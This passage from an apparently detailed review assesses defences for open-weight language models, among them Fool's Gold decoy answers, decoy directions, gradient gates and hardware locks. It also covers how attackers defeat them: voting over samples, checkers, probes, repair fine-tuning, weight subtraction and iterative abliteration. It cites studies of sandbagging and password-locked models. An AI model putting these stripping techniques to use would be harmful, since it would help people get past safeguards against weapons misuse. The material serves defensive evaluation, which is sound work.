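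An attacker who runs the model can ask the same question many times and try to pick out a good answer. Russinovich tested several ways of choosing among four answers from Qwen3-14B, including taking the one that agreed best with the others and having GPT-4.1 choose. Without access to the correct answers, no method picked an answer without a fatal flaw on more than 18% of prompts, and choosing by agreement was no better than choosing at random.

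*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains why agreement among a model's answers can fail to identify the correct one, even though independent guesses should rarely coincide. Drawing more answers makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but a vote picks the most common answer. Suppose 40% of a model's answers give the right temperature. If the rest are scattered over many values, none of which makes up more than 10% of the answers, the right one will win a large enough vote. If the other 60% all give the same wrong temperature, a vote of 65 answers picks the right one only about 5% of the time. The attacker would do better to trust a single answer, which is right 40% of the time.

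Voting over repeated answers can fail without any deception. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting makes small models less accurate on most hard science problems. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that two wrong answers were more likely to match with a model's reasoning mode on than off, in all ten comparisons. Fool's Gold exploits this weakness by training the model towards one false value for each answer.

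In the strongest of these attacks, the attacker draws 64 answers, finds the most common value for each critical element, and combines those values into a new procedure. This can succeed even if every answer contains an error. But one wrong element spoils the result, and a procedure typically has four or five. If the most common value were right 80% of the time for each of five elements, independently, all five would be right only 33% of the time.

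Russinovich ran this attack on 24 prompts for each model and got a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of them on Qwen3-14B, 25% on gemma-4-31B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. Without the defence, the figures ranged from 58% to 96% across models. The defence on Qwen3.5-27B therefore offers little protection against an attacker who asks 64 times, which costs almost no money if their machine can already run the model. Russinovich attributes the difference between models mainly to depth of training, since Qwen3-14B had four rounds of preference training and Qwen3.5-27B had one.

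The 8.3% is two prompts out of 24, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 21%. On a separate set of 50 prompts, the same attack succeeded on 16%, compared with 74% for the undefended model. The scoring may also miss some successes because it compares each element with one reference procedure. When Russinovich audited the undefended models' apparent failures, about 40% belonged to a different but coherent method. On gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.5-Air, even the undefended model failed to meet the test's minimum standard, so it is not known how well voting works on those models.

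A cautious attacker might accept a procedure only if every element wins its vote clearly. Across all 74 validation prompts, this rule accepted 15 procedures from Qwen3-14B, 10 of which contained a false element. On Qwen3.5-27B it accepted 13 of 24, and all 13 were correct. Russinovich argues that an attacker couldn't tell which situation they were in without the correct answers. That holds for a new model, but the paper reports both results, so anyone attacking this Qwen3.5-27B would know to trust a clear vote.

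The model's internal activity can also reveal which answers are flawed. Given one flawed and one usable answer on Qwen3-14B, a simple readout that averaged activity in the middle and later layers picked out the flawed one about 90% of the time, without needing labelled examples. This undermines the assumption that wrong answers can't be told apart from usable ones, at least for somebody who runs the weights and reads the research. However, Russinovich's filter discarded seven answers in eight, and an answer that passes has no obvious fatal flaw but may lack essential details. Even with labelled examples, combining such a filter with voting gave a fully usable procedure for no more than 14% of prompts.

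### Further training that ignores correctness

An attacker can also train the model without knowing any correct answers. GRP-Obliteration, an earlier attack by Russinovich and others, uses reinforcement learning to remove refusals. Its judge rewards each answer for how fully it complies, without checking whether it is right.

On Qwen3-14B, this attack removed the refusals, but 62.5% of the answers had fatal flaws when it trained a low-rank adapter, and 53% did when it adjusted every weight. On the undefended model, the same attacks produced fatal flaws in 7% and 8% of answers. The attack's own score did not reveal the flaws, because a confident false answer earns as much reward as a true one. The version that adjusted every weight scored higher on the defended model than on the undefended one.

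A second version also rewarded answers for agreeing with one another, as a substitute for correctness. It reduced the fatal-flaw rate to 32%, compared with 9% to 12% on the undefended model. That rate is well below the 90% left by abliteration and below the 40% that Russinovich required for a defence to pass. The attacked model still refused more than a quarter of requests. The agreement score stayed close to zero throughout training, so rewarding agreement probably had little effect. An attacker who made it work might do better.

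An attacker could also try to repair the model with harmless data, which had restored much of what RepNoise and TAR suppressed. Russinovich abliterated the defended Qwen3-14B and then fine-tuned it on public descriptions of ordinary laboratory methods, first with 2,000 examples and then with 20,000.

| Attacked Qwen3-14B | Answers with fatal flaws | Critical elements stated correctly |
|---|---|---|
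| Defended, no repair | 83.4% | 16.3% |
| Defended, 2,000 examples | 60.3% | 15.6% |
| Defended, 20,000 examples | 42.4% | 16.0% |
| Undefended, no repair | 20.4% | 51.6% |

The repair eliminated half the flawed answers, but the attacker gained no correct information. The repaired model left out critical details or hedged, and a vague answer doesn't count as fatally flawed. Anyone looking only at the fatal-flaw rate would have thought the repair was working, which is a reason to measure correct content as well.

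The result covers one model and one fine-tuning recipe, and the fatal-flaw rate was still falling at the largest amount of data tested. The fine-tuning also damaged the undefended model's ability to give complete procedures, so a gentler recipe might repair more. The defended model's WMDP scores show that it still has much of the relevant knowledge, so there is no general reason to rule out harmless data making that knowledge usable again.

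### How much the judge matters

Nearly all these figures depend on GPT-4.1, which judged whether each answer was fatally flawed. When GPT-4.1 gave each answer a single overall score out of ten, decoys and true answers scored almost the same, at 8.36 and 8.30. It could tell them apart only when instructed to list the critical elements and check each one.

An expert in chemical and biological weapons reviewed 140 of the answers without knowing which model had written them or how the judge, GPT-4.1, had rated them. The expert couldn't decide on 39. Among the rest, the expert confirmed 86% of the flaws GPT-4.1 had reported, but also found fatal flaws in 40% of the answers it had passed. Stricter judging raises the rates of flawed answers for undefended models too, and those rates have more room to rise.

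Russinovich estimated the effect as follows. If $F$ is the rate according to GPT-4.1, the rate according to the expert should be about

$$F' = (1 - 0.143)\,F + 0.404\,(1 - F).$$

Subtracting the undefended rate from the defended one gives

$$F'_{\text{def}} - F'_{\text{undef}} = 0.453\,\big(F_{\text{def}} - F_{\text{undef}}\big),$$

so the estimated gain falls by slightly more than half on every model. For Qwen3-14B it drops from 71 points to 32, and for gpt-oss-20b from 27 to 12. The calculation assumes that the judge is equally reliable on defended and undefended answers, which the review does not establish. It also relies on one expert and a small sample, so "roughly half" is the most precision it can support.

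With the same correction, about 49% of the attacked, undefended Qwen3-14B's answers would contain a fatal flaw by the expert's standard, compared with 19% by the judge's. Much of the unreliability that protects the public would then come from the model's own mistakes, and a more capable model would make fewer of them.

### Jailbreaks get the original answers

Fool's Gold does not protect against jailbreaks, because its training deliberately keeps the unedited model's behaviour unchanged. Russinovich tried a set of jailbreaks on the defended Qwen3-14B, which refused only 1.7% of them. Of its answers, 18.6% had fatal flaws, about the same as the original model's 20%.

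An attacker who has a working jailbreak therefore has no reason to abliterate the model. Some requests may need little jailbreaking. The original Qwen3-14B refused only 6.7% of the prompts in FORTRESS, a set of weapons-related requests that experts had worded to get past refusals. The defence protects only information that a model withholds until somebody edits its weights, and the amount depends on how strong the model's ordinary safety training is.

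## What an attacker with an independent source of correct answers can recover

Fool's Gold protects information only while the attacker can't tell the model's false answers from its true ones. An attacker can get around this with correct answers, or a way to obtain them, from outside the defended model. How much they recover depends on how much outside information they have. The experiments on Qwen3-14B suggest that even an unverified source can undo most of the defence.

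### Three levels of information

Russinovich distinguishes attackers by what they can learn from elsewhere:

- With no verified values, the attacker has only the model. They can sample as many answers as they like, but have no other evidence about which are right.
- With a checker, the attacker can find out whether a proposed value is right. The idealised form is a verify-only oracle, which answers yes or no and never supplies a value.
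- With an outside source, the attacker can get values that the defended model never proposed. The source might be a textbook, a search engine, an expert or another model.

Suppose the attacked model gives an oven temperature of 90°C for bread when the right one is 220°C. An attacker who knows nothing about baking and has only the model may well believe the answer. With a checker, they can learn that 90°C is wrong but still have to come up with 220°C themselves, while with a cookbook they can look up the right temperature.

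The weights are the same in all three cases, so a developer can't judge how safe a release is from its fatal-flaw rate without also assuming something about the attacker's information. A false value that ruins one person's experiment can be corrected by someone else who checks a reference book. Russinovich's main claim excludes anyone who can supply the correct values. Developers will find it hard to check whether an attacker can do this, because they don't know what the people who download a model already know or whom they can ask.

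An attacker can't rely on the model to check its own answers. When Russinovich had the attacked Qwen3-14B audit its answers, it flagged true and false values alike. Applying its corrections made true values false almost as often as it fixed false ones.

### What a checker adds

In the voting attack from the previous section, the attacker draws 64 answers and combines the most common value for each critical element. Russinovich repeated the attack with a verify-only oracle that covered none, half or all of the elements. The table shows how often the attacker obtained a completely correct procedure.

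| Elements the attacker can check | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| Half | 16.1% | 22.3% |
| All | 41.7% | 45.8% |

The results for the larger model are only exploratory, because a human review found that the attack rebuilt too few procedures from the undefended version for a valid comparison.

The 4.2% for Qwen3-14B is one prompt in 24. It is lower than the 8.3% in the previous section, apparently because it counts only procedures in which every element won its vote clearly.

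Checking only some of the elements can also give the attacker false confidence, because the checked values are right but an unchecked value may have won its vote and still be false. When the oracle covered a quarter of the elements, one in five of the procedures the attacker accepted contained an error.

Even with a complete checker, the attacker failed to recover a full procedure on more than half the prompts. Of 100 critical elements, 20 did not appear correctly in any of the 64 answers. A checker can rule out every value the model proposed for those elements, but that does not produce the right one. If each element independently had a 0.8 probability of appearing correctly at least once, a four-element procedure would be complete with probability $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$, close to the measured rate.

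### An average error rate is not a bound

On average, an answer from the attacked Qwen3-14B states 16.3% of the critical elements correctly. Suppose that every sample had this chance of being right about every element, independently of the other samples. The probability that the correct value appears at least once in 64 samples would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.163)^{64} \approx 0.99999.$$

The expected number of missing elements in 100 would then be about 0.001, but the actual number was 20. The errors are therefore systematic. The model gets some elements wrong nearly every time and must get others right more than 16.3% of the time.

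If a developer publishes only the average error rate, readers cannot tell how much an attacker with a checker could recover, because that depends on how the errors are spread across elements. A model that was always right about 16 elements in 100 and always wrong about the other 84 would have almost the same average as one that was right about each element one time in six. With a complete checker and 64 samples, an attacker would recover 16 elements from the first model and practically all 100 from the second. On Qwen3-14B, the attacker recovered 80.

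An attacker with a checker might also find some of the 20 missing elements by drawing more samples. If the model gives the right value 1% of the time, the probability of missing it is 0.53 with 64 samples but 0.00004 with 1,000. Other elements may be missing only because the model describes a different method from the one used for scoring.

An attacker with a checker can also propose their own values. An oven temperature between 100°C and 250°C, in steps of 10, has 16 candidates. Russinovich's oracle checked only values that came from the model, so the 41.7% does not include this kind of guessing. If the attacker can run enough checks, a checker works as well as an outside source for any element with a short list of possible values.

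In practice, however, checks may take considerable effort, and an attacker may not be able to check each value separately. Someone who can only test a whole procedure learns from each attempt only whether it worked. With five elements and three candidates for each, checking the values separately takes at most 15 checks, while testing whole procedures could take 243. The verify-only results therefore overstate what an attacker can recover by testing only complete procedures, and understate what one can recover by looking up single values and guessing.

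### Learning to spot false answers

An attacker who can check the model's answers to some questions, but not to the ones they care about, can use the checked answers to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The previous section described a version that needs no checked answers. Russinovich's probe, trained with them, had an AUROC of 0.969, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen flawed answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen usable one. Guessing scores 0.5.

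The defence itself makes the flawed answers easy to detect, since the detection score on the undefended model was at most 0.66. A classifier that read only the text of the answers reached 0.927 when given enough marked examples. But in a separate audit that tested text classifiers on unfamiliar prompts, the best reached only 0.557, so it is unclear how much an attacker could learn from the text alone.

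A good probe trained on correct answers to some questions can approximately check answers to others. Like any checker, it can only sort the values it receives, so adding it to the voting attack helped little.

The weights can still contain traces of a value that never appears in the samples. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three ordinary open models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or made a product, and drew 1,000 answers to each. They then trained a probe on answers to other questions, each marked right or wrong. On 9% of the questions, the model never produced the true answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it above every false one once the researchers had added it to the list.

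An attacker with a list of candidates from elsewhere might use the same technique to fill in missing elements. The evidence is indirect, because Gekhman and colleagues studied short answers from models not trained to deceive, and Fool's Gold may change the internal activity that such a probe depends on.

### Repair with another model's answers

The most damaging test in the Fool's Gold paper used unchecked answers from an outside model. Russinovich collected 100 harmful prompts from public test sets and had a publicly available abliterated model from a different family answer them. After he fine-tuned the attacked Qwen3-14B on those answers, the share of its answers with fatal flaws fell from 83.4% to 29.5%.

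As a control, he had the other model rewrite its answers to include fatal errors but keep their confident tone. Twenty answers had too little technical content to falsify, which left 80. He also gave the attacked, undefended Qwen3-14B the same two kinds of training. The table shows the share of critical elements that each model stated correctly after this training.

| Training after the attack | Defended model | Undefended model |
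|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 52.6% |
| The other model's answers | 38.0% | 37.9% |
| The same answers, falsified | 14.8% | 16.1% |

After training on the other model's answers, the defended and undefended models were practically equal on this measure. The attacker was still worse off than with an undefended model that had no further training: 6.8% of the repaired model's answers were fully usable, compared with 15.4%. But we can't attribute that gap to the false answers the defence had taught, because the same training also lowered the undefended model's score from 52.6% to 37.9%. A gentler procedure or a better set of answers might close the gap.

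The false answers produced no improvement, so more practice at answering harmful questions alone was not enough. The answers had to contain some truth, but they did not have to be reliable, and a small calculation shows why.

In the bread recipe example, an attacker might think that 90°C is three times as likely to be right as 220°C because the defended model outputs it more often. They then query a second model, which gives the right value 40% of the time and each of ten wrong values 6% of the time. It returns 220°C. This output is $0.40/0.06 \approx 6.7$ times as likely if 220°C is right as it is if 90°C is right, so the odds move from 3 to 1 against 220°C to about 2.2 to 1 in favour. The attacker should now choose 220°C, even though the second model is wrong more often than it is right.

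In the notation of the section on Deep Ignorance, the attacker needs only $I(S; X \mid D) > 0$, which means that the outside material gives the attacker information about the secret beyond what the training data provides. Verification would raise this quantity, but it is above zero even without verification. The calculation assumes that the second model's errors are independent of the defended model's. This is reasonable for a model from another developer, since there is no reason to expect it to share the same false values.

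Russinovich concludes that the model learns whatever claims its new training data contain, but this may not be the whole explanation. He had excluded prompts that closely resembled the test questions, so the 100 answers should not have contained the tested procedures, although they may have shared some facts with them. The 80 false answers also seem unlikely to have erased the undefended model's knowledge of other procedures, yet its share of correct elements fell by more than two thirds. Fine-tuning may instead have taught both models a general tendency to state true or false values, while their underlying knowledge stayed much the same. In that case, an attacker might need only true answers on neighbouring topics, not a source that covers the topic they care about.

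### How a few answers can unlock others

Research on password-locked models supports this possibility. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, to test whether evaluators could uncover an ability that a model was hiding.

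Fine-tuning on a single good example often restored most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one locked subject often unlocked others too, even when each had its own password, but training on a subject that had never been locked restored little.

The quality of the examples mattered. When they came from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below its own hidden level of ability. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning using only a checker that rewarded correct answers. This often worked, but it failed when the locked model initially produced almost no correct answers to reward. The 20 missing elements in Fool's Gold present the same obstacle.

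Later work has mostly confirmed that an attacker needs little. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) fully restored every locked model they tested by training it on one correct example from the task. Examples from other tasks made almost no difference to a model locked only on hacking exercises, so withholding can be limited to one kind of task. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports recovering hidden abilities from eleven password-locked models without any labels or changes to the weights.

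Fine-tuning on mostly wrong examples can be enough to recover much of a hidden ability. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained models to find flaws in computer code but not to report those a weaker model would miss. They then fine-tuned the models on the weaker model's answers to only those harder cases, which it usually got wrong. Two training steps with two examples each raised the share of hard flaws that a password-locked model reported from 0.7% to 61.4%. The original model had found 71.2% before it was locked.

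The two models were trained to withhold information in different ways, so this result need not contradict the control experiment in Fool's Gold, where false answers repaired nothing. The password-locked model left flaws unreported, so training it on any example of reporting one, right or wrong, may have been enough to change that behaviour. An abliterated Fool's Gold model already answers every question it can, so the new examples have to push it towards correct answers to undo its training.

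Taylor and colleagues warn that password locks may also be unusually easy to undo. Finke and colleagues built a tougher version by adding TAR, which trains against simulated attacks. After the same two steps, this model reported only 7.8% of the hard flaws, but it broke down soon after as training continued. Fool's Gold has no comparable protection against fine-tuning on correct answers.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tested most directly whether retraining a model on some correct answers recovers others. Deeb and Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, then retrained them on four fifths of the facts and tested them on the rest. Knowing the date of one event gives almost no information about the date of another, so any improvement on the test facts had to come mainly from knowledge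 still in the weights.

For facts that the model had learned in its original training, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of a model that had never unlearned anything. This held for all three unlearning methods, including one that trained the model on wrong answers. For invented birthdays that the model had learned in a short extra round of fine-tuning, recovery was below 35% for two of the methods. The higher figure is more relevant because dangerous knowledge in a released model comes mostly from its original training.

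Some unlearned knowledge can be recovered without any correct answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) and *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) both report that fine-tuning on harmless or unrelated material can restore it. With Fool's Gold, by contrast, training on ordinary laboratory methods made the answers vaguer but no more correct, at least for the amounts of data tested, as the previous section described.

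### Does an attacker with the answers need the model?

Russinovich did not test fine-tuning on verified correct answers, arguing that an attacker who has them doesn't need the model. This argument is convincing for single facts, as is the similar one about retrieved text in the section on Deep Ignorance.

The defence is weaker when the attacker knows some of the answers and wants others. One example is honey encryption, Juels and Ristenpart's scheme in which wrong keys produce plausible false messages. *Honey Encryption Beyond Message Recovery Security* (Jaeger, Ristenpart and Tang, 2016) proves that an attacker with unlimited computing power can always recover a message if they have a few encrypted messages whose contents they know.

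Suppose one four-digit PIN protects several encrypted card numbers, and the attacker already knows one of the numbers. They try all 10,000 PINs and keep the one that produces the number they know, which a wrong PIN would almost never do. They can then use that PIN to decrypt the card numbers they didn't know.

A language model has no single key, so the theorem doesn't apply to Fool's Gold. But Deeb and Roger's retraining has a similar effect, since retraining on correct answers to some questions recovered answers to unrelated questions. The Fool's Gold paper therefore excludes an attack that could be important. A chemist with verified answers about ordinary or mildly hazardous procedures might use them to make the model truthful about a dangerous procedure they don't know. The experiment with another model's answers suggests this could work, though it might not, given the narrow lock Taylor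 and colleagues studied.

Retrieval also weakens the argument. An attacker who can check every element of Qwen3-14B's answers is missing 20 values in 100 and knows which ones to look up. Looking up a specific value is much easier than learning a whole procedure from scattered papers, so the model would still have saved the attacker most of the work. But if the checking requires an expert who already knows all the answers, the model has saved that expert very little work.

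How much a second model helps an attacker depends on how capable it is. If it knows as much as the defended model, the attacker can use it instead. If it knows less, the results with Llama-7B suggest that its answers can still partly restore the stronger model's abilities. Attackers would have only weaker models to draw on if a developer released a defended model well ahead of every undefended one. To measure the danger, researchers would have to compare the repaired model with both its undefended version and the model that supplied the answers.

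Russinovich lists several other untested uses of outside information, including checking values by live retrieval, using a second open model as the checker, and pooling votes across several attacked models. Pooling votes could be especially effective against Fool's Gold, because models from different developers would be unlikely to produce the same false value.

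## The costs of never releasing the undefended weights

An attacker can use answers from another model to undo much of the Fool's Gold defence, but one who had the clean checkpoint, the model's weights from before the defence, wouldn't need to undo anything. Several defences therefore work only if the developer never publishes those weights and nobody leaks them. They can't protect a model that is already public. Withholding the clean weights also disadvantages honest users and outside researchers, and a defence that gives false answers creates further problems.

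### What the clean checkpoint gives an attacker

If the undefended weights are public, the simplest attack is to ignore the defended model and abliterate or fine-tune the undefended one. This works against every defence that a developer adds to a finished model, including TAR, RepNoise and SpecDef. Data filtering is an exception, because the developer never has to create an unfiltered version.

An attacker can also subtract one set of weights from the other. If $\theta_0$ is the clean checkpoint and $\theta^*$ the defended one, the difference

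$$\Delta = \theta^* - \theta_0$$

shows exactly which weights the defence changed. Fool's Gold trains low-rank adapters in the model's middle layers and merges them into the weights, so the difference is zero in most matrices and has a simple structure in the rest. For a model whose original they already have, attackers gain little by studying $\Delta$. But they could learn what the defence looks like and then search for it in a newer model whose original is still secret.

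A close relative of the original might be enough for such a comparison. Developers often publish a base model, which has had only its initial training, alongside the chat model they make from it. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) tests a way for hosting platforms to detect abliterated models, partly by measuring the share of the weight change that lies along a single direction. An abliterated Qwen3 chat model scored 1.0 against its true original and 0.77 against the base model, so the edit still stood out. The changes in Fool's Gold are less concentrated and may be harder to spot. A public base model is a problem in any case, since it has most of the knowledge and little or no training to refuse. A developer who relies on keeping the original secret would probably have to withhold the base model too.

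Russinovich describes Fool's Gold as a defence for first releases, in which the developer keeps the clean checkpoint as a private reference, and says the defence fails if that checkpoint is public. All eight models in his experiments were already public and were used as substitutes for unreleased ones, so the method cannot protect any of them now.

### Decoy Direction Optimization

Fool's Gold lets abliteration succeed but corrupts the answers that follow. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (DDO; Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) instead tries to make abliteration remove the wrong direction. It adds a strong but unimportant signal that appears mainly on harmful prompts. Attackers estimate the refusal direction from the difference in average activity between harmful and harmless prompts, and the added signal dominates that difference.

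The developer picks a few neurons that have little effect on the model and rewrites their weights. Each neuron reads a number $a$, which measures how strongly the model's current activity points in the refusal direction, and adds

$$s\,\beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)\,u$$

to that activity. Here $u$ is a decoy direction at right angles to the refusal direction, $s$ and $\beta$ set the strength, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. When $a$ is large and positive, as it tends to be on harmful prompts, the decoy grows with $a^2$. When $a$ is strongly negative, the decoy almost disappears.

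Suppose refusal contributes 1 to the attacker's difference and the decoy contributes 10. The attacker's estimate is $(1, 10)$, or about $(0.10, 0.995)$ after scaling to length 1. If they abliterate a layer that writes a pure refusal signal, $(1, 0)$, the layer will then write about $(0.99, -0.10)$, so nearly all of the refusal signal survives.

The decoys need careful training. Random decoys only reduced the attack's success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 85.1% to 72.3%, while trained ones reduced it to 1.8%. A training run takes about two minutes on one A100 chip. DDO kept the standard attack's success below 10% on models from six families, but the best of 200 attempts by Heretic, the automatic abliteration tool, succeeded on 18% of harmful prompts, compared with 88.7% without the defence.

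An adaptive attacker regained much more compliance. This attacker removes the first direction they find, estimates a new one from what remains, removes both, and continues for up to eight rounds. The attack raised compliance to 65% against a version of DDO with eight groups of decoys. The best conventionally trained defence in the comparison did only slightly better, holding compliance to 58%. The attacked DDO model was still coherent, but by the eighth round it scored 5.82 on MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of ten, compared with 7.89 for the original model.

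Muhamed and colleagues also prove a bound. For an attacker who removes one direction, the overlap between that direction and refusal is at most

$$\frac{\rho_R}{\sigma_1 - \rho},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the strength of the decoy signal, $\rho$ the strength of everything else in the attacker's difference, and $\rho_R$ the refusal part of $\rho$. In the example above this is $1/(10 - 1) \approx 0.11$, close to the true value of 0.10. But the bound applies to one fixed difference. Each round of the adaptive attack produces a new one, so the proof does not cover the attack that worked best.

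The developer also needs $k$ strong decoys if an attacker removes $k$ directions at once. If the decoys' combined strength is limited to $B$, the weakest can have a strength of at most $B/\sqrt{k}$. In one test with a single group of decoys, the attack succeeded 4% of the time when it removed one direction and 39% of the time when it removed sixteen.

DDO assumes an attacker who knows about the defence and has the released weights, but has no access to the original, undefended weights and does not fine-tune by gradient descent. The decoys are hard to find because the attacker lacks the original weights. Attackers who searched for the rewritten neurons had only partial success, because they started from an estimate that the decoys had already corrupted. With the original weights, they could find those neurons by subtracting one set of weights from the other, or simply use the original model.

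Leaving out fine-tuning is harder to justify. Muhamed and colleagues argue that most people who strip refusals use ready-made abliteration tools, which is plausible. But someone whose tool fails can then try fine-tuning, which is cheap.

They also suggest that hosting platforms could apply DDO to models already in circulation. The original weights of those models are public, so this use contradicts the assumption that the undefended weights are never released. It might still protect against people who download a hardened copy and don't look for an undefended one.

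### Gradient Immunity

*Gradient Immunity* leaves most of the weights open to training but is meant to stop harmful examples from changing them. Training passes gradients backwards through the layers from the model's output, so the defence puts a gate after the last main layer to block gradients from harmful examples before they reach the main layers.

Let $h$ be the row of numbers that reaches the gate. The developer collects these rows for a set of harmful examples and builds a fixed matrix $W$ for which $hW$ is close to zero on all of them. The gate then computes

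$$r(h) = \frac{\lVert hW \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

and blocks the gradient if $r(h)$ is at or below a threshold. Suppose every harmful example gives a row like $(3, 0)$, and $W = \operatorname{diag}(0, 1)$. The ratio for those examples is 0, so the gate blocks them. A harmless example that gives $(3, 4)$ has a ratio of $4/5 = 0.8$ and passes.

The design adds two layers. The first multiplies $h$ by the number $hWh^\top$, and the second undoes the multiplication. In the example, $(3, 4)$ becomes $(48, 64)$ and then $(3, 4)$ again. The first layer's gradient contains the factor $hW$, which is meant to make the gradient vanish for harmful examples. But together the two layers return $h$ unchanged, so by the chain rule they also pass gradients through unchanged, unless $hWh^\top$ is exactly zero. In the experiments, the blocking comes from an explicit rule that sets the gradient to zero below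 the threshold. Attackers who write their own training program can leave that rule out.

The paper excludes deleting the gate, along with other attacks on the protected part, as too expensive. But the gate was designed not to affect the model's answers, so deleting it restores the clean checkpoint without any training. The paper suggests merging part of the gate with neighbouring layers to make deletion harder, but reports only a preliminary study of this.

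The defence stopped every attack in tests that met its assumptions. The attackers fine-tuned two models on each of three harmful datasets, and in all six cases the models complied with harmful requests exactly as often afterwards as before. On one dataset, the same attack raised the undefended Llama model's compliance from 1% to 74%. But the developer had set the threshold to block every example in a reference collection that covered the attackers' data. For two of the datasets, the attack used the same 100 examples that the developer had used to build the gate. The weights can't change if the gate sets every gradient to zero, so these tests provide little evidence about an attacker with different data.

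The gate also blocks some harmless training examples, and the model cannot learn from the ones it blocks. On the hardest dataset, the gate let through 79% of harmless examples for the Qwen model and 69% for Llama. It also blocks more harmless examples if the developer builds it from too many harmful ones. In a separate test, where the gate had to block 95% of harmful examples, all harmless examples passed when it was built from about 200 harmful ones, but just over 60% passed when it was built from 500.

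Harmless fine-tuning can also disable the gate. Training on unfamiliar harmless data at a learning rate of 0.0003 reduced the share of harmful examples it blocked from 100% to zero. An attacker could therefore train on harmless data first and then switch to harmful data, without changing the protected part. The paper does not test the switch to harmful data, but its assumptions do not rule it out.

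### Locking a model to its hardware

A stricter approach is never to release weights that people can run on whatever machine they choose. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, tie models to particular chips, mainly to protect companies' intellectual property. Their soft locks make a model slower or less accurate on other hardware, and their hard locks make it useless there.

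In a hard lock, the developer scrambles the weights with a key derived from a property of the authorised device, and the device unscrambles them as it loads the model. One such key is the number of clock cycles a graphics card takes to do a series of additions. This key has at most 20 bits, or about a million possibilities, so an attacker who tried one per second would get through them all in 12 days. Clifford and colleagues slow this attack by making every wrong key produce believable weights, much as honey encryption does with messages, so the attacker has to run each candidate model to see whether it works. A stronger key uses the state of a chip's memory when it powers on, which can differ from one chip to the next. Clifford and colleagues consider that key infeasible to recover without the device.

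Soft locks are much weaker. When the researchers imitated the authorised chip's operations in software, a model with 2.7 billion weights ran at a little over half its normal speed. In some tests, a few rounds of retraining restored most of the lost accuracy.

Clifford and colleagues exclude attackers with physical access to authorised hardware and state that none of their locks provides security on its own. This exclusion removes most of the protection for an open release. If the developer authorises a common graphics card, an attacker can buy one. If it authorises only named devices, it can keep the weights from strangers, but the model is no longer open-weight in the sense used here.

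### A secret that nobody can replace

Cryptographers try to follow Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. In Fool's Gold and DDO, the clean checkpoint is a little like a key, because the design can be public as long as the original weights are not. But if the clean checkpoint leaks, every defended copy loses its protection, and the developer can't replace the checkpoint as they could a leaked key.

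The undefended weights also have to stay secret for as long as the model's abilities are dangerous. If the chance of a leak were 5% a year, it would be about 23% over five years. Clifford and colleagues point out that Meta's LLaMA weights leaked while under access controls.

Withholding the original also makes it harder for outsiders to check the defence. Russinovich measured how well Fool's Gold protects a model, and its side effects, by comparing the defended model with the original. Researchers who have only the defended weights can't repeat these comparisons, so they have to trust the developer's figures. They would also find it harder to notice other changes to the model. Russinovich warns that someone could use the method maliciously, to make a model give misleading answers under conditions they choose.

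### False answers reach honest users

People also remove refusals for harmless reasons, such as writing crime fiction or avoiding needless caution, and they often download a copy that somebody else has altered. If the original model had the Fool's Gold defence, its altered copies give confident false answers to hazardous questions whatever the user's purpose. A safety officer who asks which conditions make a reaction dangerous could be misled.

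The defence also makes the models somewhat less useful for ordinary laboratory work. Russinovich tested seven of them on 1,200 questions about details of biological protocols. On average, the defence reduced the share of correct answers by 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points before abliteration and by 2.9 points after it. The effect varied widely between models. The table gives the changes for six of them in percentage points, where "definite errors" are specific wrong values, as opposed to answers that decline to give one.

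| Model | Before abliteration | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | no change | no change |
| Qwen3.5-122B | some loss of correct answers | correct −5.6, definite errors +4.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | correct −4.2, or −1.9 over eight samples | not reported separately |
| gpt-oss-20b | definite errors +5.3, or +4.4 over eight samples | correct −9.8, definite errors +6.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | correct −3.0 and definite errors +2.9 over eight samples | not reported separately |

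The result for gpt-oss-20b is the most worrying because it affects people who use the model exactly as released. Russinovich acknowledges that the corruption in this model also affects some harmless requests. His limit on side effects would not have caught this because it measured how often a model became less helpful on harmless requests, not whether its answers were correct.

A procedure that fails could still hurt people, including neighbours and emergency workers, because a wrong quantity or temperature might cause an accident that the correct one would not. In an audit of 448 answers, errors made 6.9% of those from defended models potentially more hazardous, compared with 1.3% of the flawed answers from undefended models. Reviewers also judged 8.8% of the 1,408 written decoys potentially more hazardous. Only the largest Qwen3.5 model's preference training included a filter for such answers.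 The audit relied on judgements of text, so the real risk is unknown, but a fivefold difference is large enough to take seriously.

### Scores that ignore correctness

Most tests of attacks on open-weight models count an attack as successful if the model complies, and by that standard attacks on Fool's Gold models succeed almost 100% of the time.

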